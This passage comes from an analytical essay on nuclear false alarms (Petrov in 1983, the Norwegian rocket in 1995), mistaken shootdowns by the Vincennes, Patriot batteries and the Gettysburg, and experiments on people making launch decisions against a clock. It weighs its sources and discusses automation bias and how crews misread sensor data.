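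The value of the absence of radar confirmation as a reason for Petrov's judgement depends on when he made his report. Soviet radars would detect a missile from Montana only in roughly the second half of its flight. Until then, their screens would be empty whether or not an attack was under way. Physics Today describes the radars as able to pick up the missiles "minutes later". By then, the lack of any detection was strong evidence that there was no attack. If Petrov had already telephoned his superiors, this evidence confirmed his judgement too late to have justified it.

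He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, though many Soviet leaders were less sure. Yuri Andropov, who led the country, had set up a large intelligence operation in 1981 to look for signs of an American first strike. Less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Chatham House argues that this mistrust made a warning of attack more believable than it would have been at other times. Petrov was right about American intentions, but nothing on his console supported his judgment.

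Petrov's most specific reason for doubting the alarm was its reliability rating of 3, the highest level. Chatham House reports that this made him suspicious because the system should not technically have been able to reach that level in those conditions. Only someone who knew the software well could have used this evidence about the particular alarm. Another officer might have taken the same rating as a reason to believe the computer, which is how automation bias works. Bruce Blair, who met Petrov, thought it mattered that nobody had trained him to tick boxes and accept the computer's assessment as final.

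### How close the 1983 alarm came to a launch

In the best-known version of the story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Chatham House writes that the false alarm could "very easily" have led to Soviet retaliation. In 2000 Forden, Podvig and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", although they wrote that the launch arrangements at the time were unclear. By 2025 Podvig thought the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". He now relies heavily on an account of Soviet nuclear command that Valery Yarynich, a retired missile forces colonel, published in 2003.

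Petrov's centre reported to the Soviet leadership through three levels of command: the command post of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Even if all three had believed the alarm, the General Staff could not have ordered a launch immediately, because in peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The political and military leaders first had to agree, in a conference call, to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which switched on the channels for transmitting the order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from instruments that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decide against it.

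Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. In the 1970s, American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars gave too little time for a decision. Podvig thinks satellites did not help much with the timing, which makes sense if leaders wanted radars to confirm a satellite warning. Planners instead prepared to retaliate with whatever survived, which gave leaders much less reason to hurry if they considered that force sufficient. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, still enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

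By 1983 the Soviet Union had begun preparing to launch missiles while an attack was still in progress. Podvig calls this launching "from under attack", which sounds like the American term but means something different, because the Soviet procedure still required the first warheads to explode before launch.

Earlier false alarms also suggest that the system did not respond hastily. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting Communist Party official, without telling his superiors. Simulated data showing a missile attack from China reached every higher command post, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one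 obeyed it.

Podvig acknowledges that his sources weaken his argument. There are almost no documents about Soviet accidents, only memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His statement that there is no evidence the General Staff considered acting on the alarm is therefore less reassuring than it would be for the American alarms, where investigators left a detailed record. Even the preliminary command would have removed a physical barrier to launching and given a reserve command post conditional authority to order retaliation through the Perimeter system. Because it was not a launch order, Podvig says, the threshold for sending it was not very high.

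Still, his account is more convincing than the popular one. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and every officer above him had agreed, the radars would still have shown nothing when the missiles should have come into view, and there would have been no explosions half an hour after the alarm. For a war to start, Soviet leaders would have had to abandon their own procedure and fire on the satellite warning alone. Frightened people sometimes abandon procedures, so Petrov's report reduced a real risk, but it was not the only thing that prevented a launch.

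### A research rocket that resembled a Trident

At 06:24 GMT on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the northern lights. A week later, in the *Independent* article *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, Andrew Higgins counted 606 earlier launches from the range. According to Higgins, this rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, 21 metres long and one of the largest ever to fly from Andøya. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came down in the sea near Spitsbergen 23 minutes after launch.

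An early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west of Russia, detected the Black Brant. *False alarm, nuclear danger* explains that the radar's limited resolution allowed its operators to determine only that the rocket's height and speed were like those of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The Black Brant weighed about six tons, far less than a Trident, but radar measures an object's position and speed, not its weight.

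The Russian crews in 1995 had reason to take a single missile seriously, although Petrov had taken a handful as a sign that there was no attack. Russian officers knew of a plan in which a submarine could fire one missile before the main attack, to set off a nuclear explosion at high altitude and temporarily blind radars. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path was suitable for this.

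### The notice from Norway

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that scientists would fire three rockets between 15 January and 10 February. Norwegian authorities also put a notice on the international network for air traffic control and, on launch day, broadcast details to ships by radio.

It is unclear what happened to the letter in Moscow. Yury Fokin, a Russian foreign ministry official, insisted that his ministry had passed the information to the defence ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. The defence ministry would not comment. Others have claimed that the foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on, or that the letter got lost in the post. Fokin had an obvious interest in blaming the other ministry, but he gave precise dates that the defence ministry could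 have challenged. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar operators never received the notice, whichever office was at fault.

Even if they had, the letter might not have been enough. It gave a launch window of nearly four weeks, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions, and listed the areas where each stage would fall. It named the rocket and mentioned its four stages, but did not say how high the rocket would fly or that it was much larger than usual. An officer who had filed hundreds of similar notices might have expected another small rocket.

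The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but the agreement did not cover a scientific rocket from Norway. Norway changed its notification procedure after the incident.

### What reached Boris Yeltsin

The day after the launch, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told Interfax, a Russian news agency, that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals, and that together they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". The Moscow Times article *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* noted at the time that it was unclear whether he meant the portable nuclear command terminal. Later writers generally assume that he did. Russian leaders would use the terminal, known as Cheget, to authorize the preliminary command.

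Many Western accounts accept the story. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the radar operators alerted a duty general, who decided to pass the alarm to the highest level. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects other versions, which differ on what followed. The journalist David Hoffman wrote that the incident raised the alert level throughout Russia's strategic forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the warning reached Yeltsin's suitcase but wrote that it reportedly never reached the launch crews.

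Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day. He writes that no knowledgeable source without a stake has confirmed that anybody activated the terminals on 25 January, and that there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the next day. That evidence is slight, since Podvig's reference for it is a private message from Bruce Blair in 2014.

Yeltsin's own statements are a better reason for doubt. He said that the rocket was small and that Norway had not expected Russia to spot it, but it was large and full of radio transmitters. He also claimed that the military had known within a minute where the rocket would come down. If that were true, there would have been no emergency and no need for a nuclear terminal.

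Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he told reporters that somebody might have launched the rocket to test Russia because the press kept calling its army weak. The newspaper *Kommersant* immediately suggested that he was reminding the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The services that ran the warning system had a motive too, since a dramatic success would have helped them resist a takeover by the missile forces.

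On the day of the launch, Interfax reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, which was impossible because Russia had no missile defences in the region. The agency withdrew the story within about an hour, but the report had already moved currency markets. Hours later, anonymous defence ministry officials were still saying it was too early to know whether somebody had been testing Russia's radars (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

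The radar probably set off an alarm, which probably reached a command post in Moscow. It is uncertain whether the alarm went further that day, and Yeltsin's boast is weak evidence that it did.

### Why the alarm ended, and how serious it was

After a rocket's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, so radar crews can calculate where it will land from only a short stretch of that path. Officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they quickly saw that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and that they did not need to do anything unusual. Most accounts say this took a few minutes.

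The landing point alone did not rule out a high-altitude explosion, but the rocket flew on without exploding, and no missiles followed it. Chatham House notes that two Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and working correctly. They could have shown that no missiles were coming from those fields, but not that submarines had launched none.

Opinions differ widely on how dangerous the 1995 incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American advocate of arms control, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide and that senior officers probably advised him to launch. In the passage that Russia Matters reproduces, he prefaces the claim about this advice with "we believe" and gives no source. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a research institute of the Russian defence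 ministry, saw no danger, though an official in his position would have had reason to play it down. Podvig rated the danger three out of ten in an interview with Russia Matters.

The sceptics have the better case here too. Pry's judgement depends on Yeltsin having opened the suitcase because he thought an attack might be under way, which is the least certain part of the story. Even if Yeltsin did think so, under the procedure Podvig describes he could only have sent the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so. Relations with the United States were also fairly good, so an attack would have made little sense.

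### A false launch and a real rocket

The table sets both incidents against the steps that Podvig describes.

| Step towards a Soviet or Russian launch | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system produces an alarm | Yes | Very probably |
| Alarm reaches a higher command post | Yes | Probably |
| Alarm reaches the General Staff | Apparently | Disputed |
| Leaders confer over the nuclear command network | No evidence of it | Yeltsin said so; Podvig doubts it |
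| Leaders send the preliminary command | No evidence of it | No account claims it |
| Instruments detect nuclear explosions | No | No |

The two alarms needed different remedies. In 1983 the computer misidentified sunlight as rockets, and a sceptical officer with a second view of Montana could have shown that nothing was there. Scepticism about the equipment would not have helped in 1995, because the radar had detected a real rocket. The two-sensor rule would not have helped either, because a satellite looking at northern Norway would have detected the rocket's plume and apparently confirmed the radar's warning. The rule offers little protection when people misidentify a real object. The radar crews needed the letter announcing the launch, which was already in Moscow but had not reached them.

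The argument that either incident was not a near-catastrophe depends largely on Moscow's practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching. Russia may not keep to that practice. Its deterrence policy now allows launch on warning, and the 2024 version extends this to mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the practice has probably survived and the policy's wording may be meant to keep adversaries guessing. But he has no doubt that false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia really did move to launch on warning.

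## Aircraft shot down by mistake: the cruiser Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 led to a nuclear launch, so they can't show how a mistaken launch decision would unfold. Air defence crews face a similar decision. They have minutes or less to identify an uncertain track on a screen, and they can rarely undo a shot. Some have mistakenly shot down airliners or their own side's aircraft, and investigators have then compared what the equipment recorded with what the crews said.

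The shootdowns are better evidence of how people go wrong than of how often a president would make similar mistakes. A mistaken shootdown kills up to a few hundred people, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, so leaders might be more careful. Captains also have a better excuse for firing on weak evidence, because a captain who waits too long may lose the ship, while a president who waits still has submarines that can retaliate. And air defence crews meet thousands of real aircraft and sometimes real missiles, but no president has ever faced a real nuclear attack.

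### The seven minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had unusually good evidence because the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar data and most of the operators' button presses on tape.

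The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the cruiser's helicopter, and the *Vincennes* was already shooting at the boats when the airliner took off. A few minutes later one of the ship's two guns jammed. The cruiser turned hard at 30 knots so the other gun could fire at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the darkened control room.

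The crew also expected trouble from the air. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew did not recognize the attack in time. The United States then lowered the threshold for firing by revising its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at.

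Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 10:17. Its transponder sent code 6760 in response to radio signals from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, using the mode that civil aircraft use. Military aircraft can use that mode as well as modes of their own.

About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track on his console as it took off, but the area from which the IFF equipment received replies did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The reply appeared only briefly, but he announced a possible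 F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner's track on the large screens.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. He told the task force commander in Bahrain that he intended to engage an F-14 at 20 nautical miles if it did not turn away. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data to check the identification. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no fighter radar from the aircraft. He fired when it was 10 miles away.

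| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, with civil code 6760 | Some recalled already hearing "F-14" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet and climbing, 34 miles away, civil code only | A military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | An inbound F-14, though one officer suggested an airliner |
| 10:22 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, and 9,200 at 22 | One operator recalled announcing a descent |
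| 10:23 | About 11,000 feet, 16 miles away | The correct altitude at first, then a descent |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet and 385 knots when the first missile left | Often 7,000 to 8,000 feet, descending, at about 445 knots |

In the ship's radio warnings, operators in the control room accurately read out the aircraft's climb, from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The pilot probably never heard the warnings. He was busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers, and about half of the warnings went out on a military frequency. The warnings also described the aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, which made it hard for any pilot to know who was meant. No warning included the airliner's transponder code until the last minute, when another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, broadcast one that did.

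### How an expected fighter became a descending one

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. One of their explanations was scenario fulfilment, in which people read ambiguous data as confirming an event they already expect. A person who is convinced of a story may not notice a number that contradicts it, or may remember a different number that fits.

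The crew of the *Vincennes* had been warned about F-14s, so one stray reply was enough for them to identify the aircraft as one. They then interpreted its later behaviour on that assumption. The aircraft did not answer the radio, gave off no recognisable radar signals, and was between three and four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. All of this was compatible with an attack, but also with a busy airline pilot on an ordinary flight. Evidence that is about equally likely under both explanations should not favour either.

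Recent experience would also naturally have led a crew to assume that an aircraft it was challenging was military. In the previous month American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But this record exaggerated the odds of a fighter, because it came from aircraft that had already looked suspicious. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week, and crews seldom challenged them because most were easy to recognise.

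The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, did the most to spread the report that the aircraft was descending. He feared the gunfight was distracting the captain, so he used every gap on the internal voice circuit to report on the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's chief adviser on air defence accepted the reports without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

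Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but investigators could not establish that they had reached the same conclusion independently. The bad data on the *Vincennes* came from one man's spoken reports. This resembles the common-cause failure at NORAD in 1979, when several command posts displayed the same bad data.

Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining an outcome they already knew. Fogarty also suggested simpler mistakes. The coordinator might have called out only the distance, which was falling, and others might have taken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers on his screen. One altitude that the crew often remembered, 7,800 feet, matches the altitude on the tapes 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Some of the crew apparently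 remembered this descent as happening before the launch. Expectation could still explain why nobody questioned the reports at the time.

### The missing altitude and the reused track number

Four large screens showed Rogers the positions of ships and aircraft, but they could not show live altitude. For that he had to consult a small readout of text and numbers, which he normally left to operators with more practice. The readout gave altitude as a single figure, so an operator had to compare two readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

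A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but early in the flight the number changed to 4131. By 10:22 the old number belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away, and the tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds. Anyone who called up that number expecting the airliner would have read the other aircraft's altitude and speed.

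Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link the ships shared, because no two aircraft had carried the same number at the same time. But an operator could still have typed a number that had moved from one aircraft to another. The second aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 the crew later reported and much faster than the airliner. However, its recorded altitude of 11,900 feet does not match the crew's reports, and five seconds at one console is weak evidence. The reused number may explain the wrong speed, but not the reported descent.

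### Whether correct information would have stopped the captain

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought they were not critical, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an unidentified track assumed to be hostile, and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked within the last nine miles. He argued that Rogers was entitled to suspect that the aircraft was connected with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise. General George Crist, who headed American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

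Crist and Fogarty are more convincing. Because one piece of evidence was missing, Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the point where he had planned to shoot. A captain still looking for evidence would probably have given some weight to a report that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe's argument also makes it very hard to identify any airliner as harmless, since he thought an attacker might use a civil code or fly in a civil corridor as a disguise.

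The captain of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless. He noted its altitude of about 11,000 feet and the absence of fighter radar, and considered how close it would come to his ship, how poorly an F-14 was suited to attacking ships, and what earlier flights had done. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, he then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. His decision was easier because the airliner was not flying straight at him and he was not in a gunfight. The published timeline records no message from the *Sides* telling Rogers that the aircraft was harmless.

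The crew's mistaken account reached the public after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. All three statements were wrong. A president who hears a warning over the telephone receives the same kind of account, in which it is hard to tell a measurement from an officer's interpretation.

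### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot system uses radar and computers to track and classify approaching objects and guides missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that Lieutenant Nathan White was among the dead. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The attackers thought it was an enemy battery.

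The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, examined these incidents and published a short summary of a secret report. The batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to fight aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The system classified one of the friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

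The crews had few ways to check the classification. The Board found that the military IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Communications between Patriot and the other radars in the region were also weak. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes poor, so a battery could be "very much alone".

The crews also had very little time. The summary gives no timings for the two shootdowns, but an anti-radiation missile travelling at twice the speed of sound would cover 40 kilometres in about a minute. A crew would have to fire well before then to intercept it safely.

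Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design would be necessary against a heavy missile attack, when crews could not examine each target. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

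A very accurate classifier can still be dangerous. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries might have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. If there were two million such occasions, the two shootdowns amount to one fatal error per million. Yet the batteries fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one target in five was friendly. An operator who knew only how rarely the software made mistakes would have trusted its warnings far too much.

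This looks like automation bias in combat, but the operators were also following their Army training. The summary does not record anyone seeing contrary evidence and ignoring it, which would be the clearest sign of the bias. Laboratory experiments can better distinguish the bias from obedience. Long watches probably made the problem worse, because people find it hard to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right.

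The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, but it put equal emphasis on repairing IFF and improving the links between sensors. SpaceNews took the summary to mean that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy, which reflects only the first of these recommendations. A sceptical operator with no other data could have delayed a shot but could not have discovered that the target was a Tornado. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might have died because of the delay.

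### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's two airmen ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The second missile passed about 100 feet from its target, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

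The *Gettysburg*, like the *Vincennes*, used Aegis. Its crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who had attacked that night with drones and cruise missiles after American strikes. Expecting an attack was reasonable because the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

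Several pieces of equipment were unreliable. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The early-warning aircraft's radar had a fault, and a helicopter landing had forced the cruiser to reduce its radar coverage. Most importantly, the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on duty in the control room did not know about this malfunction.

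The Super Hornets therefore appeared as unknown contacts. If a working IFF system receives replies from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft, silence is good evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, but it is no evidence at all when the system has failed. The new shift assumed the equipment worked and so gave the silence far too much weight. Petrov's crew faced the same difficulty in 1983 when they saw no rocket plume.

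*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the naval history blog Station HYPO, claims that the cruiser's missile system queries a target before every shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. The Navy's published findings do not confirm this. If the claim is right, a broken IFF system both mislabelled the jets and disabled the last automatic check before firing.

Better preparation could have made up for the faults. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the carrier's group, and a shortage of fuel ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. Its crew took no part in planning the night's strikes, did not know when the aircraft would return, and believed all of them had landed. Investigators found that the crew had "multiple data points" indicating the jets were friendly.

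Around the time of the first shot, the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an immediate order might have been too late for the first jet, but another engagement could easily have followed.

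Both the equipment and the crew contributed, but the Navy's explanations differ in how much weight they give the equipment. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a failure by the cruiser's crew to challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. But according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior officer said that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

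The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes investigators who called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. In 1988, Fogarty wrote that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no punishment for anyone. Crist censured the air defence adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure.

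### Correct data disbelieved and wrong data believed

The failures of people and equipment came in different combinations.

| Incident | Failure of equipment or design | Failure of people or training |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Accurate radar data, but no altitude on the large screens and an IFF search area that operators had to move by hand | Operators assigned another aircraft's reply to the airliner and reported a descent; the adviser did not check |
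| Patriot, 2003 | Software classified aircraft as missiles; IFF and communications worked badly | The Army trained crews to trust the software in skies full of friendly aircraft |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF malfunctioned; Link 16 and radar coverage were unreliable | The new shift did not know about the IFF fault or the flight plan, and missed signs that the jets were friendly |

The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data but believed something else. The Patriot crews believed a wrong classification, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew treated the lack of output from a broken system as information. A rule telling crews to trust their computers might have saved the airliner, but not the Tornado. A rule telling them to rely on their own judgement would not have corrected the coordinator on the *Vincennes*, who was already doing so.

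People had a role in every shootdown, but the role varied. The captains of the two cruisers decided to fire, and Rogers also had an admiral's agreement. The Patriot operators supervised a largely automatic process, and the Defense Science Board's summary does not specify what each of them had to approve. The admiral, who was in Bahrain, had only the *Vincennes*'s report that the aircraft was an F-14, so he could not check it against another source as officers did in 1979, when they compared NORAD's warning with direct sensor data.

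## Experiments with people deciding against a clock

Investigators could reconstruct what happened aboard the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, but they could not rerun the events with better equipment or a calmer crew. Experimenters can come closer to this by putting many people through the same invented crisis, changing one thing and counting how the decisions differ. However, none of the volunteers has been president, and nobody dies if they decide wrongly.

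### The Nuclear Biscuit

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the disarmament researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of the president's decision, called the Nuclear Biscuit after the nickname of the card that carries the president's codes. Both were visiting researchers at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. According to the program, they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected their data between September and December 2021. The disarmament group Global Zero helped pay for the project.

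Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, an article for *The Guardian*, describes taking part in a session. The participant sits at the president's desk until a siren sounds and an officer leads them to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. They are probably heading for the American missile silos and would kill about two million people. Another voice talks over the first about evacuation by helicopter. The siren continues until the participant orders somebody to turn it off, which Borger took a few minutes to think of doing.

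A general then appears on a screen and points to a clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds in Borger's session. He warns that the country will lose all its silo missiles if the president has not decided before the clock reaches zero. A military aide lays out three options on paper, none of which is to wait. The first is a strike on Russian silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. The second is a larger strike on Russian forces, which would kill 10 to 25 million. The third adds industry and the leadership, and would kill 30 to 45 million.

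Participants can ask questions and give orders of their own. Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have produced the warning, and his aides told him it was impossible to know. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, to be launched only after the first missiles had landed and confirmed that the attack was real. The simulation ends when the aide displays the launch codes, so participants never learn whether the warning was true.

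Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided, as Borger did, not to respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some chose an option just to get the experience over with.

### Ninety percent or two-thirds

One press report says that 90 percent of 79 participants launched. Everyday Ambassador's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share at two-thirds. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, so the two figures must cover different people or different choices.

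The two figures may count different people, because the project had several parts. In a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe "an experiment and two controlled observations", and either figure might cover only some of these. The figures could just as plausibly count different choices. Borger ordered a nuclear strike, but not before the warheads landed, so he would count among everyone who authorized nuclear weapons but not among those who fired before the clock ran out. Kütt's remark that very few people declined to respond fits the higher figure if that figure includes every kind of nuclear response.

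Transcripts from *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) could settle this. Weiner and Kütt deposited records of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards in a public archive, but delayed their release until December 2025. Anyone who uses them to count the launches again will first have to define a launch. For now, it is safe to say that most participants launched, but neither percentage is reliable enough to use in a calculation.

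Accounts of the time limit differ too. According to the podcast, participants have seven minutes to decide, but Borger still had nearly thirteen minutes left when the general pointed to the clock, so the simulation may have had more than one version. In Borger's version, participants had more time than the seven minutes that Blair's timeline leaves a president.

### What the clock contributed

To show that participants launched because they were in a hurry, Weiner and Kütt would have needed a control group that faced the same crisis with ample time. If 90 percent of the hurried group and 50 percent of the control group launched, haste would be a good explanation. If 90 percent of both groups launched, the cause would be something else, such as the general's warning or the three sheets of paper. Weiner and Kütt presumably compared at least two conditions, since they call part of their work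 an experiment, but neither their seminar announcement nor the project's page mentions a group with more time.

A clock also affects the decision in two ways. People have less time to think, and they know they will lose the silo missiles when it reaches zero. A control group with no deadline would face neither pressure, so comparing the groups would not show which pressure affected the decision. A better design would give one group fifteen minutes and another two hours, and tell both that they will lose the missiles when time runs out.

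An experiment to test the effect of time pressure would also need more people. Suppose Weiner and Kütt had split 79 participants into two groups of about forty, and 90 percent of the hurried group launched, compared with 80 percent of the group given more time. Even if time made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that time pressure pushes people away from slow, deliberate reasoning towards fast, intuitive judgement, and leads them to trust feelings over facts. She cites a 1997 study of teams working under time stress. She adds that intuition works well most of the time but goes wrong on problems that need analysis or statistics, such as judging a missile warning.

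In a November 2025 lecture, Weiner drew the broader conclusion that emotion and intuition dominated and that people may have formed their preferences on the spot, according to a summary by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025). The claim about preferences is easier to test than the effect of the clock, because if people arrive with settled preferences, changing how the options are listed should have little effect on their choices.

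### How the list of options changes the choice

Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Daniel Post, a naval officer who used to train nuclear strike advisers at STRATCOM, tested this with three colleagues in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024, using a scenario adapted from Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In it, Iran has attacked the United States, and the Americans are winning a ground war but taking heavy losses. Respondents could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. In nearly every version the bomb would prevent all further American military deaths.

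The researchers randomly varied two numbers across fourteen surveys. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The United States would lose between 100 and 40,000 troops in the ground war, though some versions gave no number for troops.

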